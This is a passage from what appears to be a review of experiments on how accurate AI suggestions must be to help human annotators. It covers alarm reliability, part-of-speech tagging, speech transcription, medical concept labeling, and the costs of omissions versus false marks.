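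Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms did more harm than misses. Students in a flight simulation had to keep a target on track while watching for system failures, with an aid that was 60% reliable. One version of the aid caught every failure but also gave an alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong. Another never gave a false alarm but missed 80% of the failures. By Rein and colleagues' calculation, the version with false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both of the measures they used. The version with misses lowered it by one standard deviation on one measure and raised it by 0.4 on the other, and neither change was significant. False alarms seemed to damage reliance as well as compliance, in that people who had stopped believing the alarms also trusted the aid less when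 it was silent.

Wickens and Colcombe made the opposite recommendation in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots steered with a joystick while an alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. For every 80 aircraft, it made ten false alarms and ten misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots were less ready to act on the alert, but they steered better and judged collisions more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted the better steering, since a pilot who expects few misses can ignore the traffic display until the alert goes off.

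The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wickens and Colcombe compared an alert moderately prone to false alarms with a balanced one, across two separate experiments. Dixon and colleagues compared two extremes, and their false-alarm version was much more of a nuisance. In a 2006 drone simulation that Rein and colleagues include, the two kinds of error did similar damage. Both aids were 64% reliable, and *d* was −0.78 and −0.42 for the one with more false alarms and −0.43 and −0.68 for the one with more misses. When Rein and colleagues pooled all the studies, more false alarms went with worse performance, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results. Both trends fell just short of significance.

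The way people adapt does seem consistent. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked where people looked. An aid that missed targets drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, while one that raised false alarms made them slower to turn to the system the aid was monitoring. In the meta-analysis *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people more often accepted alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms was correct, and did the same with silences. As the aid got worse, checking rose somewhat more steeply for silences than for alarms, though the difference was not quite significant.

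Much of the harm in these experiments comes from interruption, or from attention taken away from flying. An annotator with a single task largely avoids both. The effects also differ when an aid recommends an answer instead of raising an alarm. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a correct diagnostic aid in a simulated control room, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice did. Without advice, people had to work out the diagnosis themselves and took longer.

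### Noticing that an aid has got worse

To adapt to an aid's reliability, people need some idea of how reliable it is, and that can change without warning. A labeling model may do well on the first batch of documents and badly on a second batch from another hospital. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large a drop in reliability has to be before people notice.

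Sixty participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches, with an aid that was either 75% or 90% reliable at the start. After at least 60 practice items, they checked the aid's answers on another 100. The aid's reliability had either stayed the same or fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button marked "Failure" when they thought that it had dropped. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to these reports. It gives the following chances that a typical participant would have pressed the button by the end of the 100 items:

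| Actual drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People noticed most of the large drops in reliability, but it took them a while. After 40 items, the chance that they had reported a 10-point drop was only about one half. Small drops are hard to detect because error counts vary by chance. A 90% reliable aid makes ten errors in 100 items on average, but anything from seven to thirteen is common, so fifteen errors could be bad luck.

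Tan and colleagues express the results as thresholds, meaning the drop in accuracy at which half of the participants would report a failure. After 100 items, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance. With the 75% aid, people were also more than three times as likely to report a failure when nothing had changed, so better monitoring alone doesn't explain its lower threshold.

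These figures are probably optimistic for annotation. The participants knew the aid might get worse, and watching for this was part of their task. An annotator trying to finish a batch has less reason to keep count of the model's errors, and if they miss some, a decline is harder to notice. A project could instead mix in items with known answers and track the model's accuracy directly.

### What 106 experiments show on average

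Most of the experiments so far used simple detectors, many of them simulated. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of human-AI combinations covers a wider range of systems. It includes 106 experiments, from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples).

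| Comparison | Average effect of combining (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| … where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| … where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The 95% confidence interval for that second difference runs from −0.39 to −0.07. Both results fit the earlier experiments, in which people improved with a good aid and would have improved more by copying it.

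The last two rows matter most for inaccurate suggestions. Where people were better than the AI, the baseline is the unaided person, so the +0.46 means that a weaker AI still improved people's work on average. In a bird identification task cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people were 81% accurate alone and the AI was 73% accurate, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people managed only 55% alone. Together they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

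This result is more hopeful than a fixed 70% threshold, but it doesn't show that suggestions of any quality will help. "Weaker than the person" includes an AI that is 73% accurate beside a person who is 81% accurate, but it could also include one that is hardly better than chance, and the average doesn't separate the two. The experiments also weren't randomly divided into those with stronger people and those with stronger AI, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast.

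The result for creation tasks is also tentative. The difference from decision tasks was statistically significant, but the gain of 0.19 was not significantly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks. An open-ended task may leave more room for dividing the work. The AI can supply routine text or a flawed first draft of some code and the person can do the rest, whereas a choice between two labels can't be divided that way.

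Comparing a human-AI combination with "the better of the two" can make the combination look worse than it is. If people and an AI are equally good, and both measured scores contain some random error, the higher score is likely to be too high, and a combination exactly as good as either will seem to fall short of it. This bias is largest in small experiments where the two are closely matched, so it can't account for large losses where the AI was far ahead.

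An average over whole tasks can also hide opposite effects on individual items, like the gains and losses that nearly canceled out in Shi and colleagues' data. Because the meta-analysis covers how well people performed, it can't show whether an annotator who did no better with suggestions finished sooner.

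## Text and speech annotation with better and worse suggestions

People who build language datasets want to know how poor a model can be before its suggestions stop saving money, so several groups gave annotators suggestions of different quality and measured speed, accuracy or both. The annotators had a single task and usually many possible answers, unlike the busy operators behind the 70% figure. Most of these experiments date from 2008 to 2016, when language and speech models were far weaker than today's.

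### Eight taggers, from poor to good

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a text as a noun, adjective, past participle and so on. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) made eight taggers of different quality by training the same program on different amounts of text. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which each word has a reference label from a set of 36.

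| Training sentences | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 37,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger accuracy | 66.5% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

Two annotators corrected the taggers' output in a basic text editor. Both knew some linguistics but had little experience with these 36 labels. Every word needs a tag, so the taggers could not leave anything out, whereas a model can miss things in the medical notes that Levy and colleagues' clinicians labeled.

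To measure speed, Fort and Sagot gave the annotators 160 sentences in groups of ten, with each tagger supplying the labels for two groups. With the best tagger, both annotators took about 2.5 minutes per group. Without suggestions, Annotator 1, who had tagged text before, needed about 7.5 minutes and Annotator 2 about 11.5.

Only the worst of the eight taggers made the annotators significantly slower. They were not significantly faster with the 96.4% tagger than with the 81.6% one. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading a sentence takes the same time however good the tags are, while correction time grows with the number of errors. Once errors are few enough, reading takes up most of the time and a better tagger saves little more. They put this point somewhere between 66.5% and 81.6% accuracy. A project could reach that level by training a tagger on about 50 hand-tagged sentences.

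Above this accuracy, better suggestions save little extra time. It is not the break-even point, since even the 66.5% tagger may have been quicker than working from scratch. The evidence that the gains level off is weak. Each group of ten sentences contained about 200 words, so annotators had roughly 37 wrong tags to fix per group with the 81.6% tagger and 7 with the best one. At three seconds per correction, fixing the extra 30 would take a minute and a half. Each annotator worked on only two groups per tagger, so the experiment could have missed a difference of that size.

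### Better for one annotator, worse for the other

To measure accuracy, Fort and Sagot had both annotators tag 50 sentences from scratch and later correct pre-annotations of the same sentences. The tagger with 81.6% accuracy pre-annotated half of the sentences, and the one with 96.4% accuracy pre-annotated the other half.

| | Weaker tagger's half: unaided | Weaker tagger's half: assisted | Best tagger's half: unaided | Best tagger's half: assisted |
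|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 98.1% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 2 | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Annotator 2 did better with either tagger than alone, while Annotator 1 did clearly worse with the weaker one. Someone who gets 98% of the tags right alone can gain almost nothing from correct suggestions and can lose accuracy from every wrong one they overlook. Annotator 2 was less accurate alone than the best tagger, so even accepting all of its tags would probably have helped.

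Each half contained just over 500 words, so Annotator 2's gain with the weaker tagger amounts to about three words and Annotator 1's loss to about twelve. Fort and Sagot thought Annotator 1's mistakes were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when they worked from scratch, though they also felt they might overlook more that way. Even with the weaker tagger, they must have corrected roughly three quarters of its errors or more, since about 18% of its tags were wrong and only 4–5% were wrong in their final versions.

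The remaining errors also differed in kind. Annotator 1's mistakes were scattered without suggestions but more systematic with the best tagger, because Annotator 1 missed some of the past participles that it tended to label as adjectives. These accounted for four of the about nine errors that Annotator 1 left in that half. Annotator 2 also left four such errors. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was 0.983 with the best tagger and 0.947 without suggestions, but they may have agreed partly because they left the same wrong tags in place.

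Fort and Sagot also review earlier projects. In the Penn Treebank project, reported in 1993, tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting the output of a tagger that got 7–9% of words wrong. Tagging from scratch also produced twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors. In a 2009 study of Hindi and Bangla, pre-annotation saved time, but consistency depended on the tagger's quality, and untrained annotators followed the suggestions more than trained ones did.

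Results on harder tasks were less encouraging. Six annotators who labeled the kind of situation a word describes did not become clearly faster with suggestions, perhaps because they were also getting faster with practice. Poor suggestions generally did not distort their judgments. Another team used software to pick out the parts of dictionary definitions but saved no significant time, which it blamed on the software's poor quality.

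### Biology papers and a model that was half right

Curators of biological databases read research papers and record which proteins interact. In *Assisted Curation*, Alex, Grover and colleagues (2008) had four curators work on four papers with no help, with a model's output, or with expert annotations that stood in for a perfect model's output. The curators did not know which kind of help they were getting.

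About 77% of the names the real model marked were correct, and it found 72% of the names it should have. When Alex and colleagues gave it the correct names to test only its ability to find interactions, only 51% of the interactions it proposed were right. To identify a protein, it offered a shortlist averaging about eight database entries, which included the right one 76% of the time.

| Help | Records entered | Average time per record |
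|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 312 seconds |
| Model's output | 141 | 243 seconds |
| Expert annotations | 170 | 205 seconds |

Curators spent 22% less time per record with the model and 34% less with the expert annotations. The imperfect model therefore saved almost two thirds as much time as a perfect one might have.

Time per record makes the gain look larger than it was, though. Multiplying it by the number of records gives about 10.5 hours without help, 9.5 with the model and 9.7 with expert annotations. With help, curators seem to have spent nearly as long on the papers but recorded more. The extra records are valuable if they are correct, but a senior curator was still checking them when Alex and colleagues published. The unaided times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 327 seconds, so four curators are too few for a precise estimate.

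The curators tended to disagree that either kind of help had made them faster. In a follow-up, one curator worked with two versions of the model's output. When the model had given a name several labels, one version repeated all of them wherever the name appeared in the paper, while the other kept only the most frequent. The curator was 28% faster with the second version but thought the first had saved more time. Timing annotators is therefore a better way to find out whether suggestions save time than asking them.

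### Syriac, where accuracy improved before speed

Classical Syriac is a Semitic language with few annotated texts, so a new annotation project has to start with weak models. Annotators analyze the structure of each word, which means choosing among many more options than in a task with 36 tags.

*Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study* (2008) describes an online experiment in which people of varying skill corrected simulated pre-annotations. Felt, Ringger and colleagues then ran a controlled study on Syriac, reported in *First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation* (2012). They also tested a tool that used each correction to update the remaining suggestions in the same sentence.

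In a preliminary analysis, pre-annotations made annotators more accurate when at least 60% of the pre-annotations were correct, but faster only when at least 80% were.

The two thresholds may not differ. A fuller analysis two years later found that both speed and accuracy improved significantly when pre-annotations were at least 70% accurate. Compared with working without suggestions, annotators were 25–35% faster and their accuracy improved by 5–7%.

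A tool can also narrow an annotator's choices without picking an answer. Carmen, Felt and colleagues (2010), in *Tag Dictionaries Accelerate Manual Annotation*, gave people a part-of-speech dictionary to use while they tagged English text. Both native and non-native speakers became faster and more accurate when its coverage was above 60%. This 60% is a different kind of figure from Felt and colleagues' 60%, because when a word is missing from the dictionary, the annotator has to consider all the tags but has no wrong answer to notice and remove.

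### When typing from scratch is faster

Transcribers can type what they hear or correct a speech recognizer's output. The usual measure of a transcript's quality is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

Gaur (2015), in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to transcribe one-minute clips of TED talks. One group of 16 typed from scratch, and nine groups of 16 corrected transcripts with error rates from 15% to 55%. Gaur produced the poorer transcripts by limiting the recognizer's search for the best wording, so the errors were ones a speech recognizer would really make. Participants had to get the final error rate below 10%, so they could not save time by leaving most of the errors in.

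Correcting a transcript was faster than typing from scratch only when its error rate was below about 30%. The time needed rose until the error rate reached about 45%, then fell because more people gave up on the transcript. When more than half of the words were wrong, 42.5% of people deleted large parts of the text and started again, compared with 7.1% when the error rate was below 30%. Transcripts with error rates between 30% and 45% therefore slowed people down, often without their noticing.

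In a longer paper with the same title, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) added an experiment in which 16 people each worked with transcripts of varying quality, and found a similar threshold. People who had seen good transcripts were less willing to abandon bad ones, so a recognizer that does well on some recordings may lead transcribers to waste more time on recordings it transcribes poorly.

In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues found that correcting a speech recognizer's text remained faster than typing from scratch at much higher error rates. Nine people, from skilled transcribers to online workers without higher education, transcribed short segments of TED talks that were difficult for the recognizer. They produced 3,304 transcribed segments, some by correction and others by typing from scratch. Correction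 was about twice as fast on average, and typing from scratch became faster only when people had to edit more than 67% of the words.

Sperber and colleagues estimated that typing a word took about 3.9 seconds. Correction added 1.8 seconds for every word in the segment, including the words that were already right, compared with 0.9 seconds when people typed from scratch. Correction is therefore faster when the reduced typing saves more time than the extra checking takes.

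Correcting the recognizer's transcripts also improved their quality, reducing the average error rate from 17.6% to 13.1%. People who typed from scratch had an error rate of 21.2%, worse than the recognizer's, mainly because of the online workers. Their transcripts were better than the recognizer's when measured by sounds instead of words, so their mistakes were closer to what the speaker had said.

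People left more errors uncorrected when the machine's text contained more errors. Sperber and colleagues therefore tested having people retype every word while they could see the machine's text. This gave better results than ordinary correction when the machine's error rate was above 20–30%, but it took longer. The range includes Gaur's 30%, but Gaur's threshold is about time, while this one is about the quality of two ways of using the same suggestion.

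Two other results show how much the setting matters. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which professional stenographers said they would prefer to type from scratch once the error rate exceeded 25%. *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, by Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger, found that adding 33% errors made no significant difference to people's performance when they entered set phrases by voice. Participant interviews suggested that the choice of phrases might explain this.

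### Why there is no single threshold

| Task | Possible answers | Work needed to correct an error | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part-of-speech tags (Fort and Sagot) | 36 | Replace one tag | 2 | Little more time saved above a point between 66.5% and 81.6% accuracy |
| Syriac word structure (Felt and colleagues) | Many combinations | Redo part of a word's analysis | – | More accurate from 60%, faster from 80% (preliminary) |
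| Protein interactions (Alex and colleagues) | Any pair of proteins in the paper | Reject the pair or change the record | 4 | Faster per record at 51% precision; no threshold tested |
| One-minute speech clips (Gaur and colleagues) | Any word | Find the error and retype it | 160 and 16 | Faster below a 30% word error rate |
| Speech segments of up to 15 words (Sperber and colleagues) | Any word | Find the error and retype it | 9 | Faster when people edit less than 67% of words |

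The two transcription studies used the same kind of talk, but their results differ by a factor of two. Their clips differed in length. People can hold a phrase of a few words in mind and immediately see where the text differs from it, but with a minute of speech they have to keep finding their place in both the recording and the text. The studies also set different standards for correction. Gaur's participants had to fix most errors, while Sperber and colleagues' transcribers could leave errors in, which takes no time. The 67% also counts only words that people edited, so it excludes errors they missed.

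The work a correct suggestion saves also differs between tasks. Fluent speakers can usually type a word as soon as they hear it, so a transcript mostly saves them keystrokes. A suggested tag saves a novice from remembering 36 labels and their special cases, and a marked protein name may save a curator from searching several pages. Suggestions for tagging and curation can therefore be less accurate than transcripts and still save time, if wrong ones are quick to reject.

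The annotator's skill matters most for annotation quality. Fort and Sagot's tagger, which was 81.6% accurate, slightly helped one annotator and harmed the other on the same sentences. Averaging the two annotators' results would have hidden this difference. A project that hired only experienced annotators would have found a higher accuracy threshold for useful suggestions than one that hired novices.

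Some of the variation comes from how researchers find a threshold. They can only test a few levels of accuracy, and often report the lowest one at which suggestions made a significant difference. A small experiment needs a larger effect to reach significance, so its reported threshold will tend to be higher.

### Where weak suggestions are still common

Speech recognition has improved greatly since Gaur's experiments, and a current model would rarely make as many errors on a clearly recorded TED talk. The thresholds from those experiments matter more for poor recordings and for languages with little training data.

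In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff compared three ways of pre-annotating an Alsatian dialect, using models with little or no training on it. Annotators still produced good labels for parts of speech and sentence structure. A model trained on closely related languages and dialects gave the best results overall, though the tools' usefulness varied between the two tasks. Annotators corrected more or less depending on how good they thought the pre-annotation was. This makes a weak model less harmful if they judge its quality correctly, but Gaur's transcribers often failed to recognize text that was slowing them down.

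Sometimes people can't realistically do the work from scratch. Live captioning normally requires trained professionals, because most people can't type as fast as others speak. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a 75-participant test of live caption correction by people without that training. Their corrections improved the captions enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing users to rate them positively for understandability. The alternative for these users may be uncorrected captions, so even a transcript that would take longer to fix than to type can be worth correcting.

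## Missing answers, false marks and omissions: which errors do harm

The tagging and transcription experiments varied how many errors a model made, but two equally accurate models can make very different errors. Levy and colleagues tested missing answers, wrong labels, false marks and omissions by controlling what their tool displayed on the medical notes described at the start.

The 18 participants came from nine US medical institutions. The paper calls them clinicians, though 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students. Each spent about eight hours on the task, in two stages. Before each stage, they practiced with feedback on sentences where the suggestions were wrong about as often as in the real notes, so they had some chance to learn how far to trust the tool.

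### When the right label is not on the list

In the first stage, participants highlighted each term themselves. Five then had to search for its label among more than 400,000 concepts. Six also saw a shortlist of ten labels, and seven saw a weakened version of that shortlist. Levy and colleagues weakened it by removing the right label for a quarter of the terms whose wording did not directly match a name in the vocabulary.

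| | No shortlist | Full shortlist | Weakened shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist contains a right label | – | 83% | 73% |
| Median time to label a term | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Median recall, all terms | 76% | 80% | 76% |
| Median recall where even the full shortlist had no right label | 52% | 49% | 48% |

Both shortlists halved the labeling time. The four-point gain in recall from the full shortlist was not statistically significant, but a study with five to seven people per group could hardly have detected a difference that small. People with the full shortlist also labeled 12% more terms than people without one, perhaps because they tired less.

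The last row of the table covers difficult terms, for which all ten labels on even the full shortlist were wrong. These lists did little harm. Participants searched beyond them 82–85% of the time, compared with 17% when a right label was on the list. They took a median of 10 seconds, the same as people without a shortlist took on these terms, and were about as accurate as those people.

Participants did much worse on the terms whose correct label Levy and colleagues had removed. These looked like terms the tool could handle, and people searched for only 73% of them. Their recall was 53%, compared with 76% in the other two groups. That is close to the 55% (73% of 76%) we would expect if they had matched the other groups on the terms they searched for and got the rest wrong. Some participants settled for a related concept, and others decided the vocabulary had no matching concept.

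A missing answer therefore did the most harm when people expected the shortlist to contain it. If two models are equally accurate, the one that fails on terms people can recognize as hard is safer than the one that fails unpredictably. Even with the weakened shortlist, people matched the unaided group's recall in half the time.

Worse lists of suggestions can lower the quality of people's work. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024), 11 people tagged 30 questions with skills while seeing an algorithm's recommendations, and 11 others did so without them. The algorithm alone found 34% of the right tags. People who saw its recommendations worked faster but found only 38% of the right tags, while people working alone found 43%. The experiment was small, and only a difference in precision (the share of chosen tags that were right) reached statistical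 significance, in an analysis that counted each response separately.

### When a label is already in place

In the second stage, everyone had the full shortlist, and most participants also had pre-annotations for 76% of the terms. The tool marked terms that exactly matched a name in the vocabulary. These boxes were all in the right place, but 15–19% of them had the wrong label. Three people worked without pre-annotations and four with them. Another five also saw a flag for high or low confidence in each label. The last five saw extra boxes around text that needed no label, which Levy and colleagues took from the real errors of existing extraction programs. (These groups add up to 17, so the paper leaves one participant unaccounted for.)

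| What the tool did | People with pre-annotations | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Right term, right label | Kept over 99% | Labeled 86% correctly (median) |
| Right term, wrong label | Kept 17% unchanged (median) | – |
| Marked text that needs no label | Kept 33% (mean) | Marked none of the examples in the paper |
| Left out a term | Marked 58% (median) | Marked 74% (median) |

Individual participants kept between 8% and 58% of the wrong labels. The person who kept 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage, and the person who kept 8% had been less accurate. Ten participants accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, which is a heart problem. Both labels sound right to someone who reads only the name, although the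 tool also displayed each label's category and offered its definition.

People were less likely to remove a false box. Even the most careful participant kept 16% of them. One box ran across two sentences ("medical conditions. Exam"), and two of the five people who saw it kept it. Another marked "sister", which is a real concept but not a medical one. The people who didn't see these boxes marked none of that text, so the suggestions caused the errors.

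The time savings were small. Where both the box and the label were right, people took a median of 5 seconds to choose a label, compared with 7 seconds without pre-annotations. Where the label was wrong, they took an average of 5 seconds longer than people starting from scratch. With the time formula given earlier, a saving of 2 seconds and a loss of 5 give a break-even accuracy of 5/7, or about 71%. Since 81–85% of the labels were right, the average saving was less than a second per pre-annotation. This estimate is rough because it combines a difference between medians with an average, and it leaves out the time spent finding terms and the 5 seconds people spent on each false box.

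In the first stage, a shortlist without the right label did not measurably slow people down. They could go straight to the search bar, whereas they have to open, judge and replace a wrong pre-annotated label. Participants nevertheless described the pre-annotations as "much faster". Some accepted them in less than a second each, and those who sped up the most tended to make more errors.

### The terms the tool left out

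The tool gave no pre-annotation for 24% of the terms. People who had pre-annotations elsewhere in the note marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for people who had none. The unaided group had only three people, so the gap could be partly due to who was in it. Levy and colleagues also compared participants with their own work in the first stage, when nobody had pre-annotations. People who were then given pre-annotations marked 12% fewer terms of this kind on average, while those who weren't marked 4% more. Only one person improved with pre-annotations. The difference between the groups was largest for compound terms such as "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart's right ventricle. People with pre-annotations marked a median of 31% of these compound terms, and people without them marked 64%.

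Participants didn't notice that they were marking fewer of the terms the pre-annotations had missed. In the exit survey, everyone who had pre-annotations said they made the remaining terms easier to tag. One participant reported double-checking for unmarked parts, but had gone from marking 63% of those terms to 37%. Screen recordings show that some fast workers dealt with all the boxes first and then went back to scan the rest of the text, which may explain the drop.

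Total recall was still slightly higher with pre-annotations. Unaided people missed 11% of the terms that the tool marked, while people with pre-annotations missed almost none of them. Combining the medians suggests that people would mark about 89% of all terms with pre-annotations and about 85% without them. Pre-annotation raised recall by about 10 points on the terms it covered and lowered it by 16 points on the others. If those effects stayed the same, a model would have to cover at least 62% of the terms to avoid lowering total recall.

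A team that checks only total recall could therefore see it improve while annotators find fewer of the terms the model misses. Those terms are the most useful for training a better model.

Suggestions with lower coverage worked better in a study of names in German news articles. In *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (Greinacher and Horn, 2018), 66 people with no annotation experience marked the names of people and organizations. The tool's pre-annotations were right for 10%, 50% or 90% of the names, and its types of error occurred in the same proportions as a real model's, with omissions making up about 70%.

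With the 50% version, people missed 36% fewer names than without pre-annotations. The share of names they annotated correctly rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, and the time per correct name fell from 8.2 seconds to about 6.5. The 10% version made no significant difference to speed or quality. Names may be easier to spot than compound medical terms, so the tool's omissions may have done less harm. But Greinacher and Horn don't report misses separately for suggested and unsuggested names, so their participants could also have overlooked more of the unsuggested ones.

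In a more recent experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators labeled the situations that sentences describe and the roles of the people and things in them. Checking a language model's pre-annotations also improved their coverage but did not noticeably speed up their work.

### Why omissions are hard to correct

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) calls missing labels the hardest errors to detect in image datasets, because a person has to search the whole image to find a missing mark but can check an existing one by looking in one place.

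Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found a similar problem among 29 software developers. They planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs, including duplicated code, misleading comments and logic errors, and asked the developers to review them. Some developers started from ChatGPT reviews that named an average of 42% of the planted flaws. These developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. Their finished reviews covered a median of 50% of the planted flaws, the same as reviews written from scratch.

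Developers who started with 42% of the problems ended up with only half of them, which is a poor result. If they had searched as well as they did unaided, and found problems independently of ChatGPT, they would have covered about 71%. Instead, they mostly stayed near the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. They found more minor issues, and took an average of 56 minutes instead of 42, though the difference in time was not significant.

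Tufano and colleagues also gave developers a review that named every planted problem, and told them it was automatically generated. Developers usually kept all of these problems in their reviews but again saved no time, since they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were willing to accept correct comments, so the poor result with ChatGPT's review came from what it left out.

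*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which false alarms and misses both did harm. Five radiologists judged 90 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with simulated AI results. For four patients with lung cancer, the AI result was "Normal". The radiologists missed 3% of these cases on their own and 21–33% with the AI, depending on how the experimenters presented the result. For eight patients without cancer, the AI result was "Abnormal", and unnecessary recommendations for a follow-up scan rose from 51% to 81–86%.

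Four cancers are too few for precise figures, and the radiologists always did the unaided session first. An explicit "Normal" is also stronger evidence than the absence of a mark. Missing marks can still mislead. Bernstein and colleagues cite a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues in which readers using detection software recognized 21% of the cancers it had failed to mark, while readers without it recognized 46% of the same cancers.

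AI reviewers can have the same weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave language models 240 lists of acceptable answers to check, after adding two wrong answers to each list or removing two right ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, caught 71% of the added answers but restored only 10% of the removed ones. Some of that difference arose because the model deleted entries too readily, striking about two from each error-free list as well. A larger model restored more of the missing answers, but only by adding many unsupported ones. Using a second model to look for omissions can therefore give annotators new false marks to review.

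### Many doubtful marks or a few safe ones

Most detectors give each possible mark a score, and a project chooses the score above which annotators see it. A low cutoff raises recall but lowers precision. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, tested whether high recall or high precision is better for people who mark faces in video so that software can hide them. The "zealous" AI proposed many faces, including doubtful ones, while the "restrained" AI proposed fewer and was more often right.

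The two versions had similar F1 scores, a common measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a video contains 100 faces. One detector marks 80 of them and nothing else, so it has 100% precision and 80% recall. A second marks all 100 faces and 25 other things, so it has 80% precision and 100% recall. Both have an F1 of 89%, but correcting the first detector's output means searching the whole video for 20 unmarked faces, while correcting the second's means deleting 25 marks that the annotator can see.

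Xu and colleagues studied 78 professional annotators who worked with the zealous AI, the restrained AI or no AI. Those with the zealous AI finished faster and found more of the faces than those with the restrained AI. Xu and colleagues later took the AI away and found that working with the restrained version had made annotators worse at the unaided task. Those annotators may have learned to expect fewer faces, or may have had less practice at judging doubtful ones.

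Both detectors were good, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when most marks are false. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Kocielnik and colleagues compared two AI scheduling assistants that were each only 50% accurate. One was set to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses, and users found false alarms more acceptable than misses.

Levy and colleagues recommend the opposite, that pre-annotations favor precision over recall, because their participants kept a third of the false boxes. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Annotators can usually tell at a glance that a shoe is not a face, but deciding whether a phrase counts as a medical concept can take judgment. Missing a face is also worse than marking a false one, because it exposes someone's identity instead of just blurring some background.

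Levy and colleagues' own figures don't always favor precision, either. A box around a real term raised the chance that an annotator would mark it from about 58% to 99%, a gain of 41 points. A false box had a 33% chance of staying in the data. If a missing term is *w* times as bad as a false mark, a box is worth showing when the probability that it is right is above

33 / (33 + 41*w*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 45%. If a missing term is ten times as bad, the cutoff drops to 7%. These figures don't include the time needed to delete false boxes, and they depend on people rejecting false boxes at the same rate even if there were many more. The box's label also has to be right or easy to correct.

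*OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) uses cutoffs nearly that low to hide people in videos of calves. Its first model proposes anything that might be a person. In the training frames, only 1,444 of 50,756 proposals (less than 3%) counted as people. A second model then discards any proposal that it considers less than 10% likely to be a person, so that a human doesn't have to. The logged human review focused on frames where errors were likely, and took one of the two researchers about 2.4 hours for a dataset of 50.8 million frames.

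On 731 test frames, the system covered all 172 people and put a false box on 3.3% of frames. The best of the other detectors tested covered 126 when limited to the same rate of false boxes. But the reference boxes were drawn while checking the system's proposals, so anyone missed by both the system and the reviewer would also be missing from the test.

The review tool also makes omissions easier to correct. It shows low-scoring candidates as dashed outlines, so the reviewer only has to recognize a person in a marked place and click to add them.

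### Warnings, and marks that appear later

If people see many doubtful marks, it would help to show which ones need checking. The confidence flags in Levy and colleagues' experiment were informative: labels flagged as high-confidence were right 90% of the time and the others 70%. But people corrected no more of the wrong labels with the flags than without them, and some said in the survey that they paid the flags little attention.

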